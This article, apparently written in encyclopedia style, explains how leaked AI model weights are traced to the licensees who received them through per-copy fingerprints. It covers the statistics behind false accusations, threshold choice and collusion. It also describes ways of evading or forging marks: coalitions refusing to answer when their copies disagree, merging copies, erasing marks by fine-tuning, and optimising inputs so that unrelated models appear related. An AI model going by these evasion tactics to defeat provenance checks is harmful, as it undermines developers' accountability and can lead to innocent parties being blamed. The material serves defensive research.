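# Wrongful attribution of leaked model weights to innocent recipients

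## How a leaked model is traced to a recipient

A developer that shares an AI model with several outside organisations can give each of them a slightly different copy. If a copy later appears on a public website, the developer checks it against its records of the copies to find which organisation received it. Wrongful attribution occurs when this method leads the developer to blame an organisation that did not leak the model. The match may be a coincidence, other organisations may have forged it, a thief may have stolen the copy, or the developer may have released the weights itself.

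Recipients are the organisations that get copies of a model, including paying licensees, business partners, outside evaluators and companies that host the model for others. Each recipient gets a marked copy, and whatever distinguishes it from all the other copies is that recipient's fingerprint, or mark. Suppose a developer licenses a model to 200 firms, and months later a copy appears online. The tracer, usually someone on the developer's staff, reads the mark in the leaked copy and names firm 17.

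### Model weights and why developers share them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. They are expensive to produce but cheap to copy. The research organisation RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who obtains the weights avoids that cost. They still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. The developer can no longer monitor or restrict how they use it.

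Many developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. Others give the weights to customers, some of whom want to run the model on their own machines so that sensitive data stays there. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, point out that this has become practical even for large models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of itself for each word it processes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

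The recipients need not be customers. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator that sends a model for recognising interference with satellite navigation to a network of monitoring stations. If one station leaks its copy, an attacker can study which kinds of jamming the model fails to detect. Limiting distribution to approved parties has not always prevented leaks. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, and it was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days.

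### Making and registering a marked copy

A fingerprint has to stay readable after a model is altered, because people who pass the model on may first train it further, prune it or quantise it (store its numbers at lower precision), sometimes for reasons unrelated to hiding its origin. A developer could also record a hash of every file it sends out, which is a short code computed from the file's exact contents. This would identify only unaltered copies, because the hash changes if even one weight is altered.

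One way to embed a fingerprint is to retrain the model briefly for each recipient. Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMarks*, assign every user a string of bits, convert it into a list of target values, and add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(fⱼ − Xw)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss on the model's task, w holds averaged weights from the layers chosen to carry the mark, X is a secret matrix, fⱼ is the list of target values for user j, γ sets the strength of the embedding, and MSE is mean squared error. Training pulls Xw towards fⱼ, while the L₀ term preserves the model's performance on its task. With 200 firms, the developer has to retrain the model 200 times.

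Liu and his co-authors avoid the repetition by assembling each copy from ready-made parts. In their default design, a fingerprint has 16 positions that can each take one of four values, which allows about 4.3 billion different fingerprints. The developer trains 64 small packages of weight changes, one for every combination of position and value. To make a copy for firm 17, the developer looks up the firm's 16 values and adds the matching 16 packages to the base model. For the two models they timed, training all 64 packages took between one and just over two hours on one graphics processor, and assembling a copy on a desktop computer took 0.6 seconds for one model and 3.2 seconds for the other.

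The developer then enters the fingerprint in a registry that links each fingerprint to a recipient. It keeps secret the registry, the unmarked base model, and any keys it needs to read the marks.

### Reading the mark from weights or from answers

When the tracer has the leaked files, it can read the mark directly from the weights. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the tracer subtracts the base model's weights from the leaked model's and calculates which of the 64 packages best account for the difference. Each package gets a coefficient, which should be near one if the package is present and near zero if it is absent. In tests on unmodified copies, the coefficients were above 0.9998 for packages that were present and about 0.0001 for the rest. The method identified every copy correctly across five language models of roughly 7 to 30 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 licensees.

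The tracer may not have the leaked model's files, because someone may be running it behind a website where outsiders see only its answers. To make tracing possible in this case, the developer trains the model to respond unusually to secret prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of keys and responses. The tracer submits a key and checks whether the model returns the matching response. *CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for code-writing models in which the developer can give each user's copy its own meaningless output string, so that the string points to that user.

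Each recipient's copy can have its own secret prompts, or all copies can share the same prompts and give different answers to them. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes both options. With separate prompts, a tracer with 200 suspects may have to try 200 sets of prompts. Shared prompts require far fewer queries, which is why *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026) builds on them.

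A model's answers are noisier evidence than its weights. Liu and his co-authors also read their fingerprints from answers, by sending 128 prompts and working out which candidate copy was most likely to have produced the replies. They recovered the complete fingerprint in 234 of 240 trials, and in 239 when they sent 256 prompts and the interface also revealed the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. They recommend reading the weights first and treating answers as supporting evidence or as grounds for a preliminary inquiry. A developer might then seek the weight files through a court order.

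### Whose model it is and whose copy it is

Showing that a leaked model belongs to the developer is a different task from showing which recipient's copy it is. Chen and her co-authors use "watermark" for a mark that is identical in every copy and "fingerprint" for one that is unique to each copy. But *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses "model fingerprinting" for both, and also for methods that recognise a model by traits nobody deliberately put there.

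In the 200-firm case, even perfect proof that the leaked model belongs to the developer leaves 200 suspects, because every firm has a copy. Karim and colleagues make the same point with ten monitoring stations. If all ten share the same mark, using it to identify the right station is no better than guessing, with a one in ten chance of success.

Before accepting a fingerprint read from a model's answers, Liu and his co-authors check that a marked copy explains the answers better than the unmarked base model does. In their tests, all the marked copies passed and all the unmarked models failed. This check protects an unrelated company from a false claim that it is running the developer's model. It does much less to protect firm 17 from being blamed for a copy that came from firm 52, since both firms' copies are marked and would pass.

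### The five premises of an accusation

An accusation against firm 17 rests on five premises.

1. The leaked model carries a readable mark. Editing or retraining may have destroyed the mark, leaving the tracer to decode noise.
2. The mark matches firm 17's fingerprint by more than chance. A damaged mark may resemble the wrong fingerprint by luck, and the risk grows with the number of recipients.
3. Nobody else could have produced the mark. Other firms might combine their copies into one that resembles firm 17's, or the developer might make a second copy with firm 17's fingerprint.
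4. The copy left from firm 17's custody. It may instead have leaked from the developer's own server or during delivery.
5. Firm 17 is responsible for its leaving. An intruder may have stolen it from a firm that took reasonable care.

Reading the mark provides evidence for the premises about readability and matching. Whether somebody else could have produced the mark depends on how the developer designed the fingerprints and who had access to the registry. The fingerprint identifies the source copy, meaning the marked copy from which the leaked weights came, but not the culprit, meaning the person or organisation that released them, because the events that determine custody and responsibility leave no trace in it.

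Researchers differ in how carefully they distinguish the recipient of a leaked copy from whoever leaked it. Karim and her co-authors state that their fingerprint identifies the enrolled recipient of a copy, and that a leak from the server looks the same as a leak from the recipient because the server also holds the issued copies. Liu and his co-authors allow for an adversary who got the weights through a supply-chain weakness, but they still say that tracing identifies the licensee who leaked them.

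In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu-1-70b" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people who tried it suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. Some thought the company had leaked it on purpose, while others thought an employee or customer had. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then attributed the leak to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the copy was watermarked. Mensch did not explain in that statement whether the watermark differed between customers or how Mistral had identified the source. A fingerprint could have led Mistral to the customer, but Mistral would have needed other evidence to identify the employee or decide how far the customer was to blame.

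### False accusations and missed leakers

Tracing can go wrong by accusing an innocent recipient or by failing to identify the one whose copy leaked. Chen and her co-authors set a separate requirement for each error, calling a low rate of false accusations "integrity" and a low rate of misses "reliability". If the developer names firm 17 when the copy came from firm 52, it makes both errors at once. If it names nobody, it misses firm 52 but accuses no innocent firm.

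The balance between them depends largely on a threshold. The tracer compares the recovered mark with each fingerprint in the registry, computes a score for how well they agree, and accuses any recipient whose score reaches the threshold. A score that reaches the threshold is a false match if the recipient's copy was not a source of the leak.

Suppose each firm's fingerprint is a random string of 64 bits, and its score is the number of bits that match the mark recovered from the leaked model. An innocent firm's fingerprint will match in about 32 places. Suppose also that someone has altered the leaked model so that the tracer has a 20% chance of misreading each bit. The source copy's fingerprint will then match in about 51 places. Both numbers vary by chance, so a threshold between them will sometimes give the wrong result.

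| Fingerprint length | Accuse at | Chance of accusing a given innocent firm | Chance of missing the source copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 44 matches | 1 in 540 | 1 in 90 |
| 64 bits | 50 matches | 1 in 280,000 | 29% |
| 128 bits | 88 matches | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

Raising the threshold from 44 to 50 makes a false accusation about 500 times less likely, but the tracer then misses the source copy more than a quarter of the time. For a fingerprint of fixed length, read with a fixed amount of error, changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of mistake.

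Karim and her co-authors tested how a stricter threshold affects tracing on real models. They averaged the weights of copies belonging to three stations, which weakens each station's mark, and tried to identify at least one of the three. With the lower threshold, they succeeded for 95% of these groups on satellite-navigation data and 75% on a standard set of images. With a higher threshold, they succeeded for 65% and 50%. Neither threshold led to an accusation against an innocent station, so in this experiment the stricter one lost about a third of the correct identifications without preventing any mistakes. It did provide a wider margin against errors too rare to show up in a test of that size.

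A longer fingerprint can reduce both risks, as the last row of the table shows, but embedding too much makes the model worse. Nasery and colleagues report that earlier methods could embed only a few hundred key-response pairs before performance suffered significantly, whereas theirs embedded 24,576 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

Developers also choose different rules for doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues train ten secret inputs into a model and count a single correct response as confirmation, so a leaker has to erase all ten to escape. They justify this low threshold by arguing that an unmarked model would never produce the customised string. This is a reasonable defence against coincidence, but it gives little protection if someone else learns the string and trains a model to repeat it. Liu and his co-authors instead have the developer make no accusation when the evidence is ambiguous.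 Karim and her co-authors add an intermediate verdict, treating a score above the threshold as only a lead unless a separate calculation confirms that the probability of a false accusation is within a preset limit. Stricter rules like these protect firm 17 from a chance match, but they do not help if its copy was stolen, because the stolen copy carries the firm's genuine fingerprint and may match perfectly.

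## Why more recipients bring more false matches

In the example with 200 firms and 64-bit fingerprints, a tracer who accuses at 44 matches has a 1 in 540 chance of accusing any given innocent firm. But the tracer compares the leaked copy with every fingerprint in the registry. If firm 52 was the source, there is a 31% chance that at least one of the other 199 firms reaches 44 matches by luck.

### The chance of at least one false match

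Let p be the chance that one innocent recipient's score reaches the threshold, and N the number of innocent recipients. Each recipient escapes a false match with probability 1 − p. If the developer drew the fingerprints independently at random, the chance that all of them escape is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so

P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for an image generator where each user receives a separately marked copy. When the result is small, it is close to Np.

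Np is also an upper limit in every case, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, which counts any overlap more than once. This holds even if the matches are related, which is useful because a developer may not know whether they are. *Spread them Apart* (Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) marks generated images and reads them for each user by comparing the brightness of pixels at positions assigned to that user. All the scores come from the same image, so they may not be independent, but the sum still limits the total error. For the 200 firms, the limit is 37%, slightly more than the exact 31%.

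The highest score among innocent recipients tends to rise as the number of recipients grows. This score matters because, as *Fingerprinting with Equiangular Tight Frames* (2011) points out, accusing the innocent user who looks most guilty is the same event as accusing at least one innocent user. With random 128-bit fingerprints, a single innocent firm matches the recovered mark on 64 bits on average. The best match among 200 innocent firms is typically about 79 bits, and among 10,000 about 85. Karim and colleagues saw the same trend in real models, where the closest innocent station disagreed with the recovered mark on 29–31% of bits when there were 10 stations and on 25–26% when there were 40.

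N is the number of fingerprints, and one organisation can have several. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2014) treats each marked copy as a separate user, even if one person holds many of them. If a developer sends 50 successive versions of a model to each of 200 firms, with a new fingerprint in every copy, 10,000 fingerprints could produce a false match.

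### An example with 10,000 fingerprints

Suppose those 10,000 fingerprints are random strings of 128 bits, and the tracer accuses a recipient if at most 32 bits are wrong. Each bit of an innocent recipient's fingerprint has an even chance of being wrong, so the tracer expects 64 wrong bits. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its average, gives

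p ≤ e^(−2nδ²)

Here n is the number of bits and δ is the gap between the fraction of wrong bits expected by chance and the fraction the tracer tolerates. In this case δ is 1/2 − 32/128, or 1/4, and the limit is e⁻¹⁶, about 1.1 in 10 million. Multiplying by 10,000 gives a chance of at most about 1 in 900 that the tracer accuses anyone innocent.

The exact probability comes from counting the strings that differ from the recovered mark in 32 places or fewer, and dividing by the number of all 128-bit strings:

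p = 2⁻¹²⁸ × [C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 32)] ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁹

C(128, j) is the number of ways to choose which j bits are wrong. The exact probability of a false match is about 1 in 156 million for each innocent recipient and 1 in 16,000 across 10,000 of them. Hoeffding's inequality overstates this risk by a factor of about 17. It is convenient for calculating how long a fingerprint should be, but a developer choosing a threshold in practice can use the exact figure and tolerate more damage to the fingerprint at the same risk.

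### How long the fingerprint has to be

To keep the total chance of a false accusation below some allowance ε, the developer can require p to be at most ε/N. Ten times as many recipients means that each comparison has to be ten times less likely to go wrong. Substituting ε/N into Hoeffding's inequality and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(N/ε) / (2δ²)

The table shows the result when the tracer tolerates a quarter of the bits being wrong and allows a total error of 1 in 1,000.

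| Innocent recipients | Allowed error for each | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 56 |
| 200 | 1 in 200,000 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 129 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 166 |

Each tenfold increase in recipients requires about 18 more bits. The length grows only with the logarithm of N because every extra bit cuts the limit on p by the same proportion, about 12% in this example, and those cuts compound. Laarhoven and de Weger study codes that must also withstand coalitions, and the length of those codes grows with the logarithm of N too.

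A developer that can't lengthen the fingerprint has to require a closer match instead. Fernandez and colleagues use 48-bit marks and allow one false positive in a million. With one user they require 41 matching bits, and with 1,000 users they require 44. The three extra bits reduce the chance of a false match with any one user from about 3 in 10 million to less than 1 in a billion, but they also make a damaged mark easier to miss. With 100,000 users, the method identified the right user for 98% of unmodified images, but for only 40% of images that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

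Lengthening the mark helps only if the tracer can still read it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, study a service that puts a different mark in the images it generates for each user. When they lengthened the marks from 64 to 80 bits, the average rate of correct attribution fell slightly. They suspect that their neural network could not embed and read long marks accurately.

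### When the calculated error rate is wrong

All these figures depend on p, and multiplying p by N also multiplies any error in p. The relevant values of p are too small to measure directly, so developers usually calculate them from an assumption about how innocent recipients' scores are distributed. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) tested this assumption for watermarks in generated text. In large experiments, the thresholds from earlier work produced far more false positives than the theory predicted, especially where the predicted rate was low.

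One cause is a reader that produces some outputs more often than others. Fernandez and colleagues found that the bits their network extracted from unmarked images were strongly biased and correlated, so they added a step to correct this. Random fingerprints give some protection without that step, because a random string agrees with any other string on half its bits on average, even if the other string is biased. But the developer draws the fingerprints once and reuses them, so a firm whose fingerprint happens to resemble the reader's usual output faces a higher risk than other firms every time the reader is used. If its bits agree with the recovered mark 55% of the time instead of 50%, its chance of a false match in the 128-bit example rises from 1 in 156 million to about 1 in 430,000.

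*BlackCATT* reports that its tracer repeatedly accused particular innocent participants. The tracer sends images to a suspect classifier and compares the labels it returns with the labels assigned to each participant. The false accusations occurred with one way of assigning labels, mainly when several participants had merged their copies, pruned the result heavily and retrained it. The retrained model had lost most of the fingerprint but had recovered its ordinary tendency to return some labels more often than others, which happened to match the labels assigned to certain participants.

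### Recipients with similar fingerprints

A recovered mark can resemble an innocent recipient's fingerprint by chance. A developer can also make false matches more likely before any leak by giving two recipients fingerprints that are too similar. If the fingerprints of firms 17 and 52 differ in only ten places, a few misread bits could cause one to be mistaken for the other.

Suppose the two fingerprints differ in d places and the copy came from firm 52. If the tracer misreads e bits, the recovered mark differs from firm 52's fingerprint in e places and from firm 17's in at least d − e. Firm 52 is therefore the closer match whenever 2e is less than d. Karim and colleagues prove the same result for a whole set of fingerprints, with d as the smallest distance between any two. They checked the condition on marks that identify which stations contributed to a shared model. It held for 159 of 160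 contributions, and those were exactly the ones the method attributed correctly.

If the tracer may misread up to 16 of 128 bits, every pair of fingerprints has to differ in at least 33 places. The chance that two random fingerprints differ in 32 or fewer is the same p as before, but now it applies to every pair:

P(some pair is too similar) ≤ [N(N − 1)/2] × p

With 10,000 recipients there are 49,995,000 pairs. Hoeffding's bound of e⁻¹⁶ for each pair gives a total of 5.6, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Using the exact p for each pair gives a total of 0.32, so the problem remains even without the loose bound. In about 27% of random sets, at least one pair will be too similar.

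The developer can eliminate this risk because it knows all the fingerprints before it sends out any copies. A computer can compare 50 million pairs in seconds. If any pair is too close, the developer discards the set and draws another, and about three sets in four will pass. This selection makes the fingerprints slightly less random, which could raise the earlier 1 in 16,000 risk by up to about 40%.

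Recipients may also join after the developer has issued fingerprints that it can no longer change. Jiang and colleagues give each new user a mark whose greatest similarity to any existing mark is as small as possible. Finding the best mark is computationally intractable in general, so they start from a random one and search to a limited extent for improvements. In a test with 64-bit marks and 100,000 users, this method attributed compressed images more accurately than random marks did for the 1,000 users with the worst results.

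Such a check only covers a stated number of misread bits. To guarantee the right answer with 32 misread bits, every pair of fingerprints would have to differ in at least 65 bits. Random 128-bit fingerprints differ in 64 on average, so no random set of 10,000 would pass, and the developer would need longer fingerprints. The check also doesn't help when the recovered mark is mostly noise, since noise can resemble any fingerprint in the registry.

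### Repeated searches and several detectors

The 1 in 16,000 figure covers one search of the registry. A developer that examines 1,000 suspicious models in a year, comparing each with 10,000 fingerprints, makes 10 million comparisons. If each comparison has a 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of a false match, the chance of at least one during the year is about 1 in 16. Lowering the tolerance from 32 wrong bits to 28 would reduce this to about 1 in 1,800. To know that it needs the stricter rule, the developer has to plan for the whole year's searches.

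Using several detectors also brings more false matches. A tracer might read one mark from the weights and another from the model's answers, and accuse a recipient if either matches. Some tracers also look for suspiciously low scores, because a leaker may have tried to flip every bit of the mark. Pautov and colleagues therefore accept either a very small or a very large number of wrong bits, which would double p in the 128-bit example.

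Karim and colleagues allow a total error probability of 1 in 1,000 for each investigation and split it equally among the high-score and low-score tests of every detector. With two detectors there are four tests, so each gets 1 in 4,000. With ten stations, this leaves 1 in 40,000 for each station in each test. The total limit holds even if the detectors tend to make the same mistakes, but it covers only one investigation, and they note that repeated investigations need their own allowance. Their main evaluation made 880 decisions at 1 in 1,000 each, so the guaranteed upper limit on the probability of any false accusation was 88%, though none occurred.

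Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores is harder to correct for. Suppose the best match among 10,000 fingerprints has 85 matching bits, and the tracer then decides that 85 is enough. If every recipient is innocent, at least one will still score 85 or more about 73% of the time, even though the chance for any particular recipient is only about 1 in 7,700. Trying several ways of reading the mark and reporting only the one that produced a match causes a similar problem. The tracer can avoid both problems by fixing the threshold, the reading method and the list of recipients in advance.

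The number of recipients matters less when other evidence has already singled one out. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checking a claim about one user from searching all users for the responsible one. If access records had pointed to firm 17 before anyone read the mark, the tracer could test firm 17 alone, and the chance of a false match would be p. If the tracer found firm 17 by searching the registry, quoting p would leave out the other 9,999 comparisons.

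### The highest score and the threshold

A tracer could skip the threshold and name the recipient with the highest score, which works well if the source copy's fingerprint is certain to be on the list. With 128 bits and a fifth of them misread, the source copy would match in about 102 places, far more than the roughly 85 expected from the best of 10,000 innocent recipients.

If the source is not on the list, following the rule always means accusing someone innocent, because some recipient must have the highest score. This could happen if the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's, if the registry is incomplete, or as a result of trying to reduce N. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a service could exclude users it has verified as trustworthy from the search. That lowers the risk of a chance match for everyone else, but if one of the excluded users was responsible, every remaining candidate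 is innocent.

Fernandez and colleagues, like Fei and colleagues, therefore name the highest scorer only if the score reaches the threshold. In the 128-bit example, when the source is missing, the threshold reduces the chance of a false accusation from certainty to about 1 in 16,000. Pautov and colleagues add that the tracer should name nobody if two users tie for the best match.

Laarhoven and de Weger instead accuse everyone above the threshold. This makes sense when several recipients may have combined their copies, since more than one could be guilty. With a single leaker, it protects innocent recipients less than the highest-score rule does, because anyone who passes the threshold by luck is accused along with the real source. Under the highest-score rule, the source would usually match better and be the only one accused.

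*BlackCATT* measured how much the rate of false accusations depends on whether the source of the suspect model is a listed recipient. The tracer made no false accusations at its normal allowed rate of one in a million, so its developers raised that rate to 10% for this test. When the suspect model came from one participant or from two working together, the tracer never accused an innocent participant, whether there were 20, 40 or 60 participants. With five colluders, it accused an innocent participant in 1.0% of trials with 20 participants, 4.2% with 40 and 1.0% with 60. When tested on 250 unmarked models unrelated to the 60 participants, it accused someone in 8.4% of cases.

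That is still within the 10% allowance, but the formula for the threshold does not include the number of participants. It would set the same threshold for 600 participants, even though an unrelated model would have ten times as many chances to match one. The formula also limits the error after a given number of queries, while the tracer updates the scores after each query and can stop as soon as someone crosses the threshold. A developer that wanted a firm limit on the total error would have to divide the allowance by the number of participants and account for the repeated checks.

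A low published error rate may also leave out the mistake that matters most to an innocent recipient, which is being blamed for an image from another user's copy. When Fei and colleagues test a search of all users, their false positive rate includes only images from unmarked models. If the search attributes an image from one user's copy to another user, that error lowers a separate measure, the rate of correct identification. Fernandez and colleagues count such errors separately as false accusations, and found none in a test with 100,000 images from 1,000 marked models.

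*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes a way to stop the number of users from affecting the first kind of error. The method uses part of a generated text for a common mark that shows whether the text is watermarked, and the rest to identify the user. The limit on false detections then stays the same however many users there are. A developer could likewise put a common mark in every copy of a model and search the registry only if that mark is present. Like Liu and colleagues' comparison with the unmarked base model, this would prevent accusations based on unrelated models, but a genuine copy with a damaged fingerprint could still be matched to the wrong recipient.

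## False matches in language-model fingerprints

A tracer who can see only a suspect language model's answers usually scores each recipient by counting the secret prompts for which the model gives the answers trained into that recipient's copy. The risk to an innocent recipient depends on how often a model gives those answers without having been trained to.

### Plausible but uncommon answers

Nonsense answers give the best protection against coincidental matches. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier methods use unusual prompts or answers, such as strings of random tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), because an unmarked model is very unlikely to produce the expected answer. But whoever runs the leaked copy can filter out nonsense, and a model that learns hundreds of random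 answers gets worse at ordinary tasks.

Nasery and colleagues use ordinary English prompts and answers that are plausible but uncommon. Their method, Perinucleus sampling, gives the model a prompt and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. It excludes the "nucleus", the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen level, such as 80%, and picks at random from the k tokens ranked just below it. If a prompt asks for a weekend hobby, "reading" and "hiking" might fall inside the nucleus, while "pottery", "chess" and "sailing" come just after it. With k = 3, the developer draws one of those three and trains the copy to give it. For a longer answer, the model continues from the chosen token with the most likely text.

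Perinucleus answers are already plausible outputs for the model, so training it to give them changes it less. This let Nasery and colleagues fit 24,576 fingerprints into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned marked copies on Alpaca, a standard set of example instructions and responses. Over 60% of the fingerprints survived in copies with 8,192, and 77% survived in those with 1,024, compared with 9% for random answers to English prompts under the same training settings. Those settings protect the model's general performance. Without them, 97% of the Perinucleus fingerprints survived, but the model's average benchmark score fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

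### The limit on false matches

Nasery and colleagues give an upper limit on the chance that an innocent model matches:

P(false match) ≤ exp[−(2/M)(m − M/k)²]

The tracer sends M secret prompts and needs at least m trained answers to make an accusation. The developer drew each answer from k candidates, so an innocent model should match at most M/k answers on average. The formula applies when m is higher than M/k. It is Hoeffding's inequality again, with a match probability of 1/k instead of 1/2.

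The table uses k = 3 and multiplies the limit by 200 to cover 200 innocent recipients. The last column uses an assumed 60% chance that each trained answer in the source copy survives fine-tuning.

| Prompts sent (M) | Matches required (m) | Limit for one recipient | Limit across 200 recipients | Chance of missing the source copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 0.004 | 0.77 | 83% |
| 64 | 48 | 1 in 4.5 billion | 1 in 22 million | 99% |
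| 256 | 128 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 7,500 | 0.05% |

A limit of 0.77 on the chance of a false match across 200 firms gives almost no protection against accusing an innocent one, though 12 matches out of 16 might look convincing if firm 17 were the only suspect. The limit is this high partly because the formula is loose. If an innocent model has exactly a one in three chance of matching each answer, the true probability of 12 or more matches is about 1 in 1,260, which lowers the limit across 200 firms to 16%, still far too high for an accusation.

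If the tracer requires matches on 48 of 64 prompts, a false match is extremely unlikely, but a source copy that has been fine-tuned would almost never reach the threshold. Being able to embed thousands of fingerprints is useful because the tracer can test more prompts. With 256, the tracer can require matches on only half of them and still keep both false matches and missed sources rare.

A developer could also draw each answer from more candidates. With k = 10, 12 matches out of 16 would give a limit of about 1 in 3,700 across 200 recipients. But the extra candidates are less likely answers, and Nasery and colleagues found that fingerprints with a lower initial probability survive fine-tuning less well. Longer answers do not improve the guarantee, because only the first token is chosen at random.

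### What the limit assumes

The formula holds however the innocent model behaves, because the developer chose the fingerprint's answers at random. Whatever that model outputs after a given prompt, the developer had at most a one in k chance of drawing the same answer. This is also true when the tracer tests firm 52's copy for firm 17's fingerprint. Both copies come from the same base model, but firm 52's copy was not trained on the answers drawn for firm 17.

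The developer must therefore have drawn the answers at random and kept them secret. *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that an accuser who chooses the ownership test instead can make unrelated models appear to match, by using "easy" inputs that many independent models classify correctly and with high confidence. Registering the inputs with a timestamp stops an accuser from inventing a test after seeing the suspect model, but not from registering easy inputs in advance.

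The one in k limit also applies only if the innocent model has not learned from the marked one. Suppose a company trains a model on answers from firm 17's chatbot. If those answers include some of firm 17's trained responses, the company's model may repeat them, and the limit no longer applies. Nor does it apply if somebody deliberately copies the fingerprint into another model.

### Sharing fingerprints among recipients

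If every recipient has entirely different fingerprints, several recipients can evade tracing by running their copies side by side. They send each prompt to all the copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving the same fingerprint to many recipients. They create M fingerprints in total and assign each one to each recipient independently with probability p. The tracer tries all M prompts. Each time the suspect model returns a trained answer, every recipient who was assigned that fingerprint gains one point, and the recipient with the most points is named. (Here p is the probability of assignment and not the chance of a false match, as it was earlier.)

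The source copy should score Mp points, because it returns all the answers it learned. Any other recipient shares each of those fingerprints with probability p, so its expected score is Mp². With M = 2,048 and p = 0.243, the source should score about 498 and another recipient about 121. Luck makes little difference to this gap, since even the highest score among 2,047 innocent recipients would typically be about 155.

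The paper gives these expected scores as Np and Np², although it defines N as the number of recipients. The score is a count of fingerprints, so N must be an error for M. The mistake is easy to miss because the paper's experiment also has 2,048 recipients.

For a coalition of up to K recipients, Nasery and colleagues prove that the tracer will name at least one member with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of fingerprints is of the order of

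M = O(2ᴷ Kᴷ⁺¹ log(N/δ))

The number of fingerprints needed grows only logarithmically with the number of recipients, N, but much faster with the number of colluders, K. The factor 2ᴷ Kᴷ⁺¹ is 32 for two colluders, 648 for three and 500,000 for five. Nasery and colleagues expect only small coalitions in practice, because running K models makes every answer K times as expensive. That argument does not cover colluders who merge their copies into one model, which costs no more to run than a single copy.

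The proof assumes unanimous response, meaning that the coalition gives any answer that all its copies give. Three colluders who refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree would still reveal the fingerprints that all three carry, about 29 out of 2,048. Each colluder would score 29, while an innocent recipient would score about seven. If the colluders fine-tune their copies first, some of those 29 answers may disappear. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work.

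The experiment tested coalitions of three with four strategies: giving the majority answer, giving the minority answer, refusing to answer when the copies disagree, and following the worst-case strategy from the paper's proof. The tracer named a colluder almost every time once M exceeded about 2,048, which put roughly 500 fingerprints in each copy. The rule always names the highest scorer, so every failure in this experiment was a false accusation.

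The rule fails in a different way if the source is not on the list. If the leak came from a copy that the developer marked for internal testing but never registered, the leaked model would return about 498 trained answers, and the tracer would name whichever of the 2,048 registered recipients scored highest, at about 155. Even if an unrelated model returned 20 of the answers by chance, the tracer would accuse a recipient, typically one with a score of about 12.

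A minimum score of 250 would prevent both mistakes. A source copy that had lost 40% of its fingerprints would still score about 299 and would fall below the minimum only about once in 1,000 cases. But the three colluders who refuse to answer when their copies give different answers would score 29 each and escape, so a minimum that suits a single leaker can let coalitions go undetected.

### False positives measured on unrelated models

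Gloaguen and colleagues tested three unmarked models five times each and detected their fingerprint in none of the 15 tests. Their method trains a model to favour certain tokens, determined by a secret key, whenever it answers in French. The tracer sends French prompts and checks whether those tokens appear more often than chance would explain. The developer can set the false-positive rate in advance, which makes the method more precise than the experiment alone suggests. Even if the true false-positive rate were 18%, 15 independent tests would produce no detections about one time in 20.

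Published false-positive rates often don't measure the chance of accusing an innocent recipient. *FPEdit* (2025) reports a rate of 0%, but this refers to secret prompts colliding with ordinary user queries. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) fine-tunes a model on 100 chosen texts and later checks whether the suspect model has memorised them. Its false-positive rate, fixed at 5%, is the share of other texts that the test mistakes for memorised ones.

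Larger experiments test whether one model descends from another. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) tested around 700 variants of five base models and kept false positives near zero. *Stemma* (2026) compared 770 pairs of models, 672 of them unrelated, and reported how many related pairs a method finds while wrongly matching at most 1% of the unrelated ones. *SetPrint* (2026) used the same 1% limit on 13 source models and 149 other model instances.

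A 1% false-positive rate is useful for comparing methods but too lenient for tracing a leak. Across 200 innocent recipients, it would allow two false accusations on average. *SetPrint* also reports the best detection rate that any threshold could achieve at 1% false positives on its test data. A tracer has to choose a threshold before knowing which suspects are innocent, so they may do worse.

Some methods produce many more false matches when the inputs change. *SELF* (2025) examines two earlier tests of whether models are related, both based on a model's internal values as it processes chosen inputs. One, REEF, gave severe false positives with some datasets. The other, HuRef, could be manipulated. Optimising the input over 100 rounds raised the measured similarity between two unrelated models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B, from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

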